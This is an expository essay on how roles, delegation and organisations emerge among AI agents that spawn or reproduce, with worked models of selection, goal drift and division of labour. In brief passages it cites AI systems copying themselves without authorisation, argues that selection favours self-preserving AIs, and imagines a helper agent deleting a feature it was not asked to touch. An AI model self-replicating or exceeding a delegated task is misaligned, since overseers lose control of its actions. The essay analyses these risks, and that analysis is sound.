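# How roles and organisations emerge in societies of reproducing artificial agents

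## Agents that reproduce, and why their societies might organise themselves

An artificial agent is a computer program that acts in an environment, observes the results and adjusts what it does next. Some agents can create other agents and give them work. A population of such agents may develop specialists, leaders and organisations that outlast their members, without any programmer specifying these roles or organisations. Older research simulates populations of very simple agents, often with a form of evolution taken from biology. Newer research runs groups of large language models and records how they interact.

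### Agents, models of agents, and emergence

This definition follows the one in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook. It is broad enough to cover both a simulated ant following a scent trail and a program that plans a software project.

A large language model on its own only continues text. The textbook describes a language-model agent as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompt, runs the tools the model calls for (a web search, say), keeps track of the state of the work and then calls the model again. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes each turn *t* of this loop as starting with a context, *c*ₜ, which is the text the model can read at that moment. The model uses this context to produce a response, the name of a tool and the inputs for that tool. The harness runs the tool and appends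 the model's output and the tool's result to the context, making *c*ₜ₊₁. An agent therefore has two different parts: the weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and a context that grows as the agent works. Two agents can share every weight and have nothing else in common, so when one agent creates another, we need to consider separately what the child inherits in its weights and in its context.

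An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual agents follow local rules and the researcher observes the pattern that results. Each agent is usually just a position, a few numbers and a rule for what to do next. The researcher can change a rule and run the model again to see whether the pattern persists, which she could not do with a real city. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households on a grid move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* cites it as a case in which slight preferences can segregate an entire community.

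The segregated city in that model appears even though no household seeks it and no line of code describes it. Fromm calls this emergence, meaning large-scale order that arises from local interactions among many elements. A researcher may know every local rule and still have no description of the whole. Much of the order comes from feedback, since each move changes the neighbourhood that other households then respond to. Fromm adds that the agents need not be simple, although emergence is easier to follow when they are. With language models, the source of the order is harder to identify because their training text is full of managers, committees and ranks. When a population of them produces a manager, the role may have come from their interaction or from that text, though nobody designed it in either case.

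An agent with a large goal, such as maintaining a big software product for a year, might create ten others and give each a part of the job, and these might create more. As agents finish, fail or use up their budgets, new ones replace them. After many replacements, an observer might find that some agents no longer repair anything and only assign work to the rest. We can then ask what caused this change and who benefits from it.

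A society in which some agents supervise others could arise in several ways. Agents inclined to assign work may have left more successors than agents inclined to do it. The first agent may have decided early on that it needed supervisors and created some. Or agents with crowded contexts may have handed work on for lack of room, until they did nothing else. Whoever set the goal has reason to care which of these happened. Supervisors that the first agent designed exist because it judged, perhaps wrongly, that they would serve the goal, whereas supervisors descended from agents that assigned work exist because those agents left more successors, and they may make the work better or worse. What the users want a structure to achieve (its intended function) can therefore differ from the effect that keeps it in existence (its emergent function).

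### Three processes called reproduction

Copying with random variation is the process closest to biology. In an evolutionary simulation, a new agent receives a copy of its parent's parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, usually with small random changes. Agents that do well leave more copies, and this doesn't require them to aim at improvement or have any other goal.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work through a stripped-down case. Every agent in a lineage takes action *a* with an inherited probability *f*, and otherwise takes action *b*. In each generation the environment, which is the same for everyone, makes *a* succeed with probability *p* and *b* succeed the rest of the time. An agent that chose the successful action has *m* offspring; the others have none. A large lineage thus grows by a factor of *mf* when *a* succeeds and *m*(1 − *f*) when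 *b* does, and its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

A lineage's growth per generation is highest when *f* equals *p*. Any other value of *f* lowers this growth by *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)). A lineage that always took the likelier action would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

If *p* is 0.7, a lineage with *f* at 0.5 falls behind one with *f* at 0.7 by about 8 per cent per generation. Under these equations, the better lineage takes about 56 generations on average to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, or about 168 if it starts as one agent in a million. Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case has no mutation, so selection can only act on behaviours already present, and they prove that adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts rare.

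Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (2000) complained in *Deliberate Evolution in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents in simulations of this family are passive and "evolution just happens". They built a prototype in which one agent deliberately creates another to a specification. The creating agent starts with the properties the new agent should have, such as the ability to look for information. It breaks those properties down until each corresponds to an available building block, assembles the blocks into a structure and performs a creation action. The simulated world then alters its own running code to include the new agent. In their example, a personal assistant creates an agent to research a client's question, receives the findings and answers the client. The researcher agent need not resemble the assistant at all. Designs competed little because the prototype generated few options.

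Current language-model systems routinely spawn agents, meaning that they create new agents to do pieces of work. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code can both start helper agents, and that Codex returns their results to the parent. In the version described in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a parent given a document of 1,772 entries writes a short program that starts one helper per entry and runs them side by side. Each helper uses the same underlying model and has the parent's tools, including the power to spawn helpers of its own. It does not have the parent's context, but receives its entry, some relevant excerpts and instructions on the form of the answer. It finishes by writing its result to a file. By default, spawning stops at a depth of three. With GPT-5 throughout, this arrangement scored 81.36 per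 cent on a test of reasoning over long documents, against a published 71.75 per cent for a single coding agent on the same model, so spawning can evidently improve results without any evolution.

Other systems pass on a little more. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, gives each helper the relevant part of its parent's context, and a setting determines whether the two share a memory. A parent that writes long individual instructions for each helper is also partly designing it, so spawning and deliberate creation differ only in degree.

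| Process | What the new agent inherits | What varies | What decides which agents leave successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with random variation | The parent's parameters; in some models a share of its resources | Random changes to the parameters | Survival and resources, or a score that the researcher sets |
| Deliberate creation | The structure its creator designs; nothing of the creator's own has to pass on | The specification | The creator's judgement that it needs another agent |
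| Spawning | The same model weights and tools, and a prompt; sometimes part of the parent's context or memory | Mainly the task and the instructions | The workload, the budget and the depth limit |

Working systems combine features from different rows of the table. Lo and Zhao compare their Darwinian case with two others. In the Lamarckian case, agents learn during their lives and pass the improvement on. In "agent-directed" evolution, an agent produces several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that test well, is close to the agent-directed case. Lo and Zhao find that, if learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest. If the evaluation is faulty, though, faster evolution only produces the wrong behaviour sooner.

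### What natural selection requires

Selection is the spread of inherited traits whose bearers leave more successors. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated its standard conditions in 1970 and again in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares the two versions. In the 1978 version, individuals differ from one another, the differences are partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes a textbook by Mark Ridley that also lists reproduction as a condition, which needs to be stated for programs even though it can almost be taken for granted in animals.

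Many systems that people describe as reproducing lack one of these. The helpers that Lumer and colleagues describe barely vary, because they all run the same model at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. An agent created in the way Brazier and colleagues describe may have nothing in common with its maker, in which case it inherits nothing. Helpers in a spawning tree do differ in their number of offspring, but only because their entries differ. A helper with a complicated entry may start several helpers while its neighbour starts none. The new helpers carry no trait that made their parent prolific, and nothing accumulates from one level to the next.

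A society can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still not change in the expected direction. Suppose that agents which assign work have more offspring on average, and that their offspring also tend to assign work. Assigning would still not become more common if the assigners with many offspring were the ones whose offspring did not assign, while those whose offspring did assign had few. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces two of Lewontin's conditions with the single condition that a parent's number of offspring covaries positively with the average character of those offspring. To show that selection produced the supervisors in the software example, a researcher would need family records good enough to check for this covariance.

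Trends are a poor substitute for such records. In a counterexample from Godfrey-Smith, two variants average the same number of offspring per parent, but one reproduces twice as fast and takes over. Agents that spawn early could come to dominate a society in the same way. Selection can also keep the mix of types in a population stable, if each type does better the rarer it is. An observer who looked only for change would miss this selection.

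It also matters what is being copied. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 simultaneous agents had reached a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in about 88 hours. They liken the search to evolution because the agents tried variants, kept the promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts. In that description, approaches to a proof have successors. An agent could last the whole run without producing another agent, even as those approaches were replaced.

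How far AI systems in general meet the conditions is disputed. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they do, because AI agents differ in their algorithms and data, new ones build on old ones, and the more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving ones tend to replace the others. He makes the same case for legal systems and catchy ideas. The conditions are easy to meet when read this broadly, and knowing that a system meets them is little help in judging how fast anything will change or who is in charge.

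In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat control as the central issue. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry uses this distinction to argue for less alarm, saying that present methods of variation and selection are domesticated because humans define the tests and control reproduction at every stage. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The two sides are therefore fairly close on the present facts, but disagree about how near the danger is and how well breeding works, given that a breeder can only test how a complex system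 behaves and may miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. That seems right for language-model agents, whose weights may stay fixed for months while the agents copy and alter prompts, notes and code.

### Turnover

Some experiments include turnover, the replacement of a population's members through birth and death, while others keep the same members from start to finish. In *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, language-model agents in a simulated world have fixed lifespans and spend energy to produce offspring, which inherit their personality traits with mutation.

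Whether agents are replaced affects what an observer can conclude from a lasting pattern. If the same twelve agents run throughout and one of them always gives the orders, that agent's memory may fully explain the pattern. If none of the original twelve remains and some agent still gives the orders, the arrangement has passed to the newcomers through inherited traits, written records, or instructions from their makers.

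Selection needs a lot of turnover, as the 56 generations in the worked example suggest. A spawning tree with three levels has very little, and a parent outlives its helpers because it waits for them to finish, so no helper ever takes over its role. If supervisors appear in such a tree, selection among its agents is unlikely to be the cause. The instructions each agent gave the next are the first thing to check.

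## How goals pass from one agent to another

When the first agent in the software example creates ten others, it has to pass part of its goal to each of them. It can ask them to do something, or it can build them with the goal of doing it. Sometimes it doesn't need to do either, because another agent is about to do the work for its own reasons. In all these cases the first agent delegates, meaning that it relies on another agent to achieve a goal it holds. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that a theory of agents needs a theory of delegation, because one of the main conceptions of an artificial agent is something that does a task on another's behalf.

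### Weak, mild and strict delegation

What one agent delegates to another is a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define a task as an action paired with the state of the world that it produces. On their definition, agent A weakly delegates a task to agent B when six conditions hold:

1. A has the goal of achieving the task.
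2. A believes that there is another agent, B, with the power to achieve it.
3. A believes that B will achieve it in time and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to.
4. A prefers to achieve it through B.
5. A has the goal of achieving it through B.
6. Because of that goal, A also has the goal of not doing the task itself.

The first four conditions make up A's trust in B, and the last two make up its decision to rely on B. A "belief" here can be just a stored record that a program acts on. For example, an agent that needs a software library updated might notice that another agent updates every library on Fridays, so it removes the task from its own list and waits. The second agent doesn't have to know that anyone is relying on it.

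*Delegation and mental states*, by Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, lists mild delegation between the weak and strict kinds. In mild delegation, A induces B to act without any agreement between them. For example, if A needs the library and B repairs every failing test it meets, A might leave a failing test where B will find it.

In strict delegation, which other writers call strong delegation, agent A makes a request and agent B accepts it. Both then believe that A is relying on B and that B has committed itself to A, and each knows that the other believes this. B has also adopted A's goal, meaning that B has the goal because A has it and only for as long as A does. Delegation in organisations often involves more. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* describes an "institutional" kind in which B also receives resources and takes over a responsibility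 or duty.

These differences matter most when something goes wrong. If the agent with the Friday habit switches to monthly updates, it has no reason to warn anyone because it made no promise, whereas an agent that had accepted a request would know whom to tell.

Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, express the boundary between exploiting and inducing in a formal logic. They call the first passive delegation and the second active. In both, agent *i* wants agent *j* to bring about some result φ in the future, and does not believe that φ already holds. Active delegation also requires that

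Belᵢ ¬Stit₋ᵢ F Stitⱼ φ.

Stit abbreviates "sees to it that", F means "at some future time" and −*i* stands for all the agents except *i*. The formula means that *i* believes the other agents' choices do not guarantee that *j* will ever bring about φ. So *i* believes it must do something if *j* is to do the job. A final clause rules out cases in which *i* believes that φ will come about whatever *j* does. Lorini and colleagues prove that an agent intends the other agent to do the job when it delegates actively but not when it delegates passively.

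Passive delegation is slightly looser than weak delegation, since *i* only has to think it possible that *j* will act unprompted, whereas in weak delegation A has to believe that B will. Active delegation covers both the mild and the strict kinds, because the formula doesn't include *j*'s consent. In this logic, tricking another agent into doing a job is the same as signing a contract with it.

### Closed tasks and open goals

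A also has to decide how much to leave to B. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, A specifies the task completely and B only carries it out. An instruction such as "Replace version 2.1 of this library with version 2.3 and run these four tests" is close to this. In open delegation, A specifies only an abstract action or a result. For example, an agent told to keep the product's libraries safe has to find out which ones are at risk, decide what counts as safe and choose a plan. A can also leave the timing open by telling B to act "if it is the case" and letting B judge when that is.

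A may delegate openly because it lacks a skill or wants to save effort. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that A also often knows too little about the situation B will meet to specify the task in advance. If A openly delegates only part of its plan, B may not know the other parts, and A does not know how B will carry out its part. The two can then collaborate on a plan that no agent knows in full, although at least one agent knows each part. Much of what later looks like an undesigned organisation could grow from this arrangement alone.

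The drawback is that B may return something A did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help. B may do exactly what A asked, do more than A asked, or reach the result by a different method. In the most extreme case, "hyper-critical" help, B serves an interest that A had overlooked, and neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves its result. For example, an agent asked to update a library might find that the feature using it leaks passwords, and delete the feature instead. That may well be the best thing to do, but it could also wreck the work of a third agent that was building on the feature, perhaps without A or B knowing. So a goal may change for better or worse as it is passed down, even when B means well.

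A must also decide whether to check the result itself, have B or a third agent check it, or skip the check. B has more autonomy when the task is more open-ended, when A does less of the checking and when A leaves more decisions to B.

### A child that already wants the goal

Suppose a parent wants a product's libraries kept up to date and builds a child whose program gives it that goal. It isn't obvious that this is delegation, because the parent sends no request for the child to accept.

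Once the child is running, all six conditions for weak delegation can hold. The parent has the goal, believes that the child can and will achieve it, and leaves the work to the child. But it would be odd to say that the parent exploits what the child would have done anyway, because the child would not exist without the parent. Before the child exists, the second condition fails because no agent has the power to do the task.

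In the terms of Lorini and colleagues, a parent's reliance on its child seems active while the parent is building it, because the parent believes that the child will do nothing unless the parent intervenes. Once the child is built, the reliance is passive. Their logic assumes a fixed, finite set of agents, so it covers the building stage only if we count the child as a member of that set before it exists.

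The case clearly fails as strict delegation, both because there is no agreement and because the child's goal does not depend on the parent keeping it. An adopted goal lapses when the agent it came from drops it, but the child keeps its goal even if the parent changes its mind or shuts down. If the child builds children in the same way, the goal can outlast every agent that had a reason for it.

*Delegation as a communicative act* defines delegation more strictly, as a specific kind of communicative act by one agent towards another. This would exclude a goal that the parent builds in without communicating it. The distinction is hard to apply to language-model agents, because a helper's first prompt is both a request to it and part of its design.

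When a parent builds a goal into its child, it seems best to treat this as two steps, an active one in which the parent builds the child and a weak one in which it relies on the child. This fits the broad definition of delegation. It also shows that the parent cannot cancel the goal unless it builds in a way to do so.

### Dependence and power

Agents that meet as strangers cannot choose what the others want, so each has to find a partner with some reason to help. Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994) proposed a way for an agent to identify possible partners in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*. Sichman (1998) explains the method and builds a system on it in *DEPINT*. Each agent keeps a record of every other agent's goals, plans, resources and possible actions. To build its dependence network, it lists its plans for each of its own goals, the actions in each plan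 that it cannot perform, and the agents that can perform them.

Agent A depends on agent B if B can help or hinder A in achieving a goal, and this gives B power over A. Two agents that need each other for the same goal are mutually dependent, which favours cooperation. If they need each other for different goals, their dependence is reciprocal and they can trade. Dependence can also be unilateral.

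Sichman uses a research laboratory as an example. One member works on multi-agent systems and wants to publish a paper, but can't typeset it in LaTeX. Two others, one in telecommunications and one in signal processing, can both typeset. Each of these two has agreed to review a paper in the other's field but can't assess it alone, so they can trade reviews. The multi-agent researcher needs help from one of them but has nothing that either wants. He can turn to one if the other refuses, so he is better off than if he needed both.

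If the signal-processing researcher in this example couldn't typeset either, he and the multi-agent researcher would both need the telecommunications researcher for their papers. The signal-processing researcher could still offer a review in return, but the multi-agent researcher could only ask. The telecommunications researcher would gain power over both colleagues without learning anything, giving an order or receiving a title. If he were slow to answer, the other two would have to plan their work around him.

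A fourth researcher in Sichman's laboratory could weaken this power. He can typeset and wants to write the same multi-agent paper, but has no plan for it. The two are mutually dependent according to the multi-agent researcher's plan. Sichman's agents prefer that kind of partner because neither has to worry that the other will take a favour and not return it.

Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, argues that such structures can emerge spontaneously, without the agents' awareness, and then affect what the agents think and do. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes objective dependence, which exists whatever anyone believes, from subjective dependence, which an agent believes exists. Awareness still changes the outcome, because agents bargain according to what they believe. If the telecommunications researcher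 doesn't know that his colleagues need him, he can't ask for anything in return, and an agent that wrongly believes it needs another may give something in exchange for help it could do without.

### Contracts and positions

A dependence network shows an agent whom it could ask, and the contract net gives it a procedure for asking. Reid Smith designed the procedure for networks of processors that share the work on a large problem (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). An agent with a task to hand over becomes the task's manager and announces the task to the others. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the eligibility conditions, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Eligible agents that want the task send bids. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to the agent it prefers, which becomes the contractor and later reports the result.

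For example, a manager might announce a test that needs a Windows machine, with bids due in ten seconds. Two of five agents have such a machine. One offers to finish in twelve minutes and the other in forty, so the manager awards the test to the faster agent. This is strict delegation, with the agreement spread over three messages (the announcement, the bid and the award). Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that the great majority of systems of cooperating agents work in this general way, with one agent making a request and another committing to fulfil it.

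The role of manager in a contract net is not fixed by design. A contractor that finds its task too large can become a manager by splitting the task and announcing the parts, so goals may pass down a long chain of contracts. Bidding does not remove inequalities in how much agents depend on each other. If a task needs a Windows machine and only one agent has one, the manager has no bids to compare and must accept that agent's terms.

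An agent may also be able to delegate because of its position. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) separates the roles in an organisation from the agents that fill them, and the organisation's objectives from the agents' own goals. It does not assume that the agents share the organisation's objectives. It reduces responsibility to "initiative", so that the role with the initiative for a result has to act on it. A task can then go to a role, and whichever agent fills that role has to deal with it.

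One example comes from the Dutch gas market. Before liberalisation, the state acted as a monopolist and directed a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. Its power to give them tasks came from its role, so anyone else in that role would have had the same power. Liberalisation abolished both the role and the power. The remaining parties could then contract directly with one another, but they had to coordinate their own work, which required abilities they had not needed before.

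### Creating an agent to do the work

Contracts and roles are of little use if every suitable agent is busy. The agent with the task may then be able to make a new agent by one of the reproduction processes described earlier.

*Agent Cloning* (Shehory, Sycara and colleagues, 1998) treats copying as a remedy for overload. An agent with too much to do can pass tasks to others that have the right abilities and time to spare. If it finds none, it can copy itself to a computer on the network with spare capacity and hand over part of the load. Agents can also merge or shut down when the load no longer justifies them. Because a clone starts with its original's abilities, the original needs to tell it little beyond which tasks to take, but the clone also inherits the original's faults.

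In *Organization Self-Design of Distributed Production Systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992), each agent is a set of if-then rules with a working memory. When demand rises and an agent can't respond quickly enough, it splits into two agents and divides its rules between them. When demand falls, two agents can merge and free a processor. To split and merge safely, agents track how their rules depend on and interfere with other agents' rules.

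A split of this kind changes the relations between agents as well as their number. Suppose one rule reads a sensor and another uses the reading to raise an alarm. Inside a single agent, the reading passes from one rule to the other without any agreement. If the split puts the rules in different agents, the agent that raises the alarm depends on the agent that reads the sensor. Merging the two agents removes this dependence. The organisation changes with the workload without anyone planning its structure, although its designers did write the rules for splitting and merging.

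Deliberate evolution, the design process that Brazier and colleagues built, gives the parent more control over the child and more chances to alter the goal. The parent may adopt the wish for a new agent from another agent. It then turns the wish into requirements, marking some as firm and others as preferences. It concentrates on one subset of them at a time and may change the requirements as the design proceeds.

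The creator breaks the requirements down in steps. For example, it divides the ability to communicate in both directions into sending and receiving, then divides each of those into reasoning about communication and carrying it out. Each step depends on the creator's knowledge of how structure produces behaviour. The creator may reinterpret the original goal several times before the child exists, so the child has no chance to ask for clarification during this process.

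### What survives a chain of handovers

Suppose that each handover keeps the goal intact with probability 0.95, that losses are independent, and that an altered goal never recovers. After five handovers the goal is intact with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If every agent has three children, the fifth generation contains 3⁵ = 243 agents. On average, about 188 of them act on the original goal and 55 on an altered one.

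The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of each handover. If each handover preserves the goal with probability 0.99, the goal survives five handovers with probability 0.95, but at 0.90 that falls to 0.59. Researchers cannot tell from whole-system scores which value is realistic. The test score that Lumer and colleagues reported for their tree of helpers counts correct final answers, and a wrong answer could come from a garbled instruction, a misread entry or a mistake in combining the results. To isolate the loss of the goal, a researcher could put a checkable requirement in the first instruction, such as never deleting customer records, and then check at every level whether the agents' instructions still contained it and whether the agents followed it.

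Early errors also do more damage than late ones, which the average doesn't show. Each of the first agent's three children has 81 descendants in the fifth generation, so a bad handover to one child spoils the goal for a third of that generation. A bad handover to an agent in the fifth generation affects only that agent. The chance that at least one of the first three handovers goes wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

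The assumption that agents make mistakes independently is the least plausible of the assumptions when the agents are copies. Suppose the goal is to remove unused accounts. The user means accounts that nobody has opened for a year, but the model takes "unused" to mean accounts with no purchases. Each copy that receives the instruction is likely to make the same mistake, because the mistake comes from their shared weights.

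In the extreme case, the model misreads 5 per cent of goals and every copy misreads the same ones. A goal that survives the first handover will then survive the rest, so the chance that it lasts through five rises from 0.77 to 0.95. But the failures also happen together, so one time in twenty all 243 agents pursue the wrong goal. With independent losses, that would happen about once in 8,000 times, roughly the chance that all three first handovers fail. Real chains probably fall between these cases, since each parent rewords the task and may turn a sentence the model reads correctly into one it misreads.

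Shared misreadings also make checking harder. If a check at each handover restored half of the goals already gone wrong, the goal would be intact after five handovers with probability 0.91 instead of 0.77. The checker would need the original instruction and would have to read it differently from the agent that got it wrong. A third agent running on the same weights may look independent but still approve the deletion of every account that has never bought anything. Agreement among all 243 copies would add little, since they could all be repeating one mistake. A different model might catch the mistake, and so might a test the user wrote before the first handover.

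## What counts as a role

Researchers use the word "role" in at least three senses, so the agents in the software example that only assign work may have the role of supervisor in one sense but not in another.

### Positions, regularities and contributions

People who design organisations of agents usually use "role" to mean a position. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, by Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, treats a role as more or less an office, such as prime minister. The designer writes down its responsibilities, permissions and interactions with other roles before any agent fills it. The paper's running example is a coffee filler, which must refill the pot whenever it is empty, tell the workers when there is fresh coffee, and never let the stock run out. It is permitted to read the machine's status and change the recorded stock level. One agent can hold several roles,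 and many agents can hold the same role, at once or in succession.

*A Formal Framework of Virtual Organisations as Agent Societies* (McGinnis, Stathis and Toni, 2010) defines a role as a label and a set of messages that its holder may send or receive under stated conditions. For example, a requester may ask to buy a service, and a provider may accept or refuse. A role defined this way exists even if no agent ever adopts it.

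Behavioural ecologists, and many people who run simulations, start instead from regular patterns in individuals' behaviour. They record who does what, and say there is a division of labour when individuals' tasks differ more than they would by chance. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes six learning agents in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. When all six belonged to one team, two usually learned to pick apples most of the time and four learned to clean. The paper calls these learned patterns roles, although no designer assigned them.

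A role can also be a contribution to a larger system, such as the heart's role of pumping blood. *A colony-level optimization model provides a potential mechanism* applies this idea to ants. It measures the value of one more ant on a task by how much that ant adds to the colony's gross productivity. Each further ant on the same task adds less, so the colony gains when ants switch to tasks where they add more, until one more ant would add the same amount on any task. The model determines the proportion of ants on each task but not which ants do it.

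An agent's regular activity may contribute little. In the paper's example of independent learning in the river game, one of the six agents cleaned and the other five lived off its work. The agents specialised sharply, but the river stayed dirty and few apples grew, so a second cleaner would probably have contributed more than the fifth picker did.

In a society whose members come and go, a useful definition of a role is a stable pattern of activity or expectation that one agent can take over from another. This definition covers both positions and regularities that nobody planned. A role does not have to benefit the society, because it may persist without doing so.

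### Three hard cases

| Case | Is it a position? | Is it a regularity? | Is it a contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent does one task only because it stands near it | No, unless a rule ties the task to the place | Yes, while the agent stays there | Yes, if the task matters to the whole |
| Nobody follows the agent called "coordinator" | Yes, if duties or permissions come with the title | Only as a habit of sending instructions | No |
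| A task passes daily between identical agents | Yes, if the rules define the duty | Within each day, but not over many days | Yes, for whichever agent has the task |

In the biological theory of "foraging for work", an agent works on whatever is near it, so an ant's location in the nest influences its task. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argues that an ant is a forager only while it forages, and that if it forages again tomorrow, it does so because it tends to remain in the situation that made it forage today. In *Ants in a Labyrinth* by Richardson, Christensen and colleagues (2011), simulating workers along a single line was enough to produce a spatial pattern of individuals and an uneven spread of activity. A researcher can test whether a regularity depends on place by moving the agent and checking whether it keeps its task. For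 a language-model agent, "near" might mean that the relevant files are already in its context.

A designer can create a coordinator just by putting the title in a prompt, but the other agents may ignore it. If the prompt also gives the coordinator authority to assign work, the position formally exists whatever the other agents do. A title with no duties or permissions would not be a role even under Wooldridge and colleagues' definition. An ignored coordinator could do harm if its messages fill the contexts of agents that then disregard them.

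Whether agents that rotate through a task look specialised depends largely on how long the observer watches. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bumblebees, calculates each colony's specialisation both day by day and with the days pooled. Two identical agents that swapped tasks every midnight would look completely specialised in the daily figures, but not at all specialised in figures pooled over an even number of days. Gordon regards such interchangeability as a strength of insect colonies, because a worker on one task can replace a worker on another, whereas a restaurant's janitor can't replace a missing chef.

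### Measuring the division of labour

To put a number on a regularity, a researcher can count how often each agent does each task. Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*, proposed a measure based on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the agent tells us about the task. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the share of all recorded acts in which agent *x* does task *y*, *p*(*x*) the agent's share of all acts, and *p*(*y*) the task's share. The mutual information in bits is

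*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over every pair of agent and task.

Suppose two agents do equal amounts of work on two equally common tasks. If each does only its own task, an observer who knows which agent is acting also knows the task. Two of the four agent-task pairs then have a share of 0.5 each, and the other two have none. Each of the first two adds 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit.

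Now let each agent spend 80 per cent of its acts on its main task and 20 per cent on the other. The shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the total is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.28 bits.

An agent that splits its work evenly between tasks scores 0. The scale is far from proportional, so an agent that does its main task four times out of five may sound like a specialist but scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

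To compare groups of different sizes, researchers normalise the result to lie between 0 and 1. Ramesh and Taborsky (2026), in *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, divide it by √(*H*(*X*)*H*(*Y*)), where *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the agents' shares of the work, −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), and *H*(*Y*) is the same quantity for the tasks. Both entropies equal 1 bit in the example, so normalising doesn't change the result. If one agent does all the work, or the group does only one task, the divisor is zero and the measure is undefined.

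With this normalisation, the score can fall as a population grows, even if its agents stay equally specialised, so a society that reproduces could appear to lose its division of labour. Suppose four agents share two tasks equally, with two full specialists on each. Knowing the agent identifies the task, but knowing the task only narrows the agent down to two candidates, so the normalised score is 0.71. With a hundred agents divided between the tasks in the same way, it is 0.39.

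*Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, avoids mixing the two directions by also reporting separately how well the individual predicts the task and how well the task predicts the individual. The finding in its title also shows that strong specialisation need not be good for the specialist or the work. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure* (2023) examines the related problem of comparing a proposed grouping with a known correct one. It shows that the usual normalisations can change scientific conclusions and recommends dividing by the entropy of the correct grouping alone. The nearest equivalent here would be to divide by the entropy of the tasks, which gives full specialists a score of 1 at any population size.

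Dividing the counts by a different number adds no information about expectation or authority. Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. The counts are the same whether the coder waits for every test result or never looks at one. To find out whether the coder expects results, a researcher could delay the tester and watch whether the coder waits, complains or carries on. An agent that sends a hundred instructions also gets the same score whether the others follow ninety of them or none. To find evidence of authority, a researcher has to compare what the recipients do after an instruction with what they would have done without it.

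The counts also belong to particular agents, so they can't show whether anyone else could take over the activity.

### The replacement test

Researchers can use turnover to test whether an activity is a role. When an agent with a distinctive activity dies and a newcomer arrives, they check whether the newcomer takes up that activity. Births and deaths create vacancies throughout the run, whereas in a fixed population the researcher has to remove an agent to create one.

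One success proves little, because if a fifth of all agents test software, a newcomer will become a tester one time in five even if the old tester's death has no influence on it. If five testers die in turn and a newcomer takes up testing each time, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce that run only about once in 3,000 cases. The researcher should also record when existing members take over a role, since an experienced coder may move into testing while the newcomer takes over the coding.

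Inherited behaviour can look like a role. After a tester dies, its child may test software because it has its parent's parameters, and would do so in any society. Researchers can check for this by placing similar children in societies that already have enough testers. If the children test there too, they are probably following an inherited disposition. If they test only where there is a vacancy, the society's needs or expectations must be affecting them. Researchers also need to control for location, since a newcomer that starts in the dead agent's place may simply work on what it finds there.

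Experiments can easily miss such evidence, as Ramesh and Taborsky's did. The researchers kept cichlid fish in eleven groups of ten. The groups evicted members 13 times over 33 trials, and the researchers quickly replaced the evicted fish. But observers could tell the fish apart only by size class, so nobody could check whether a replacement took up its predecessor's task.

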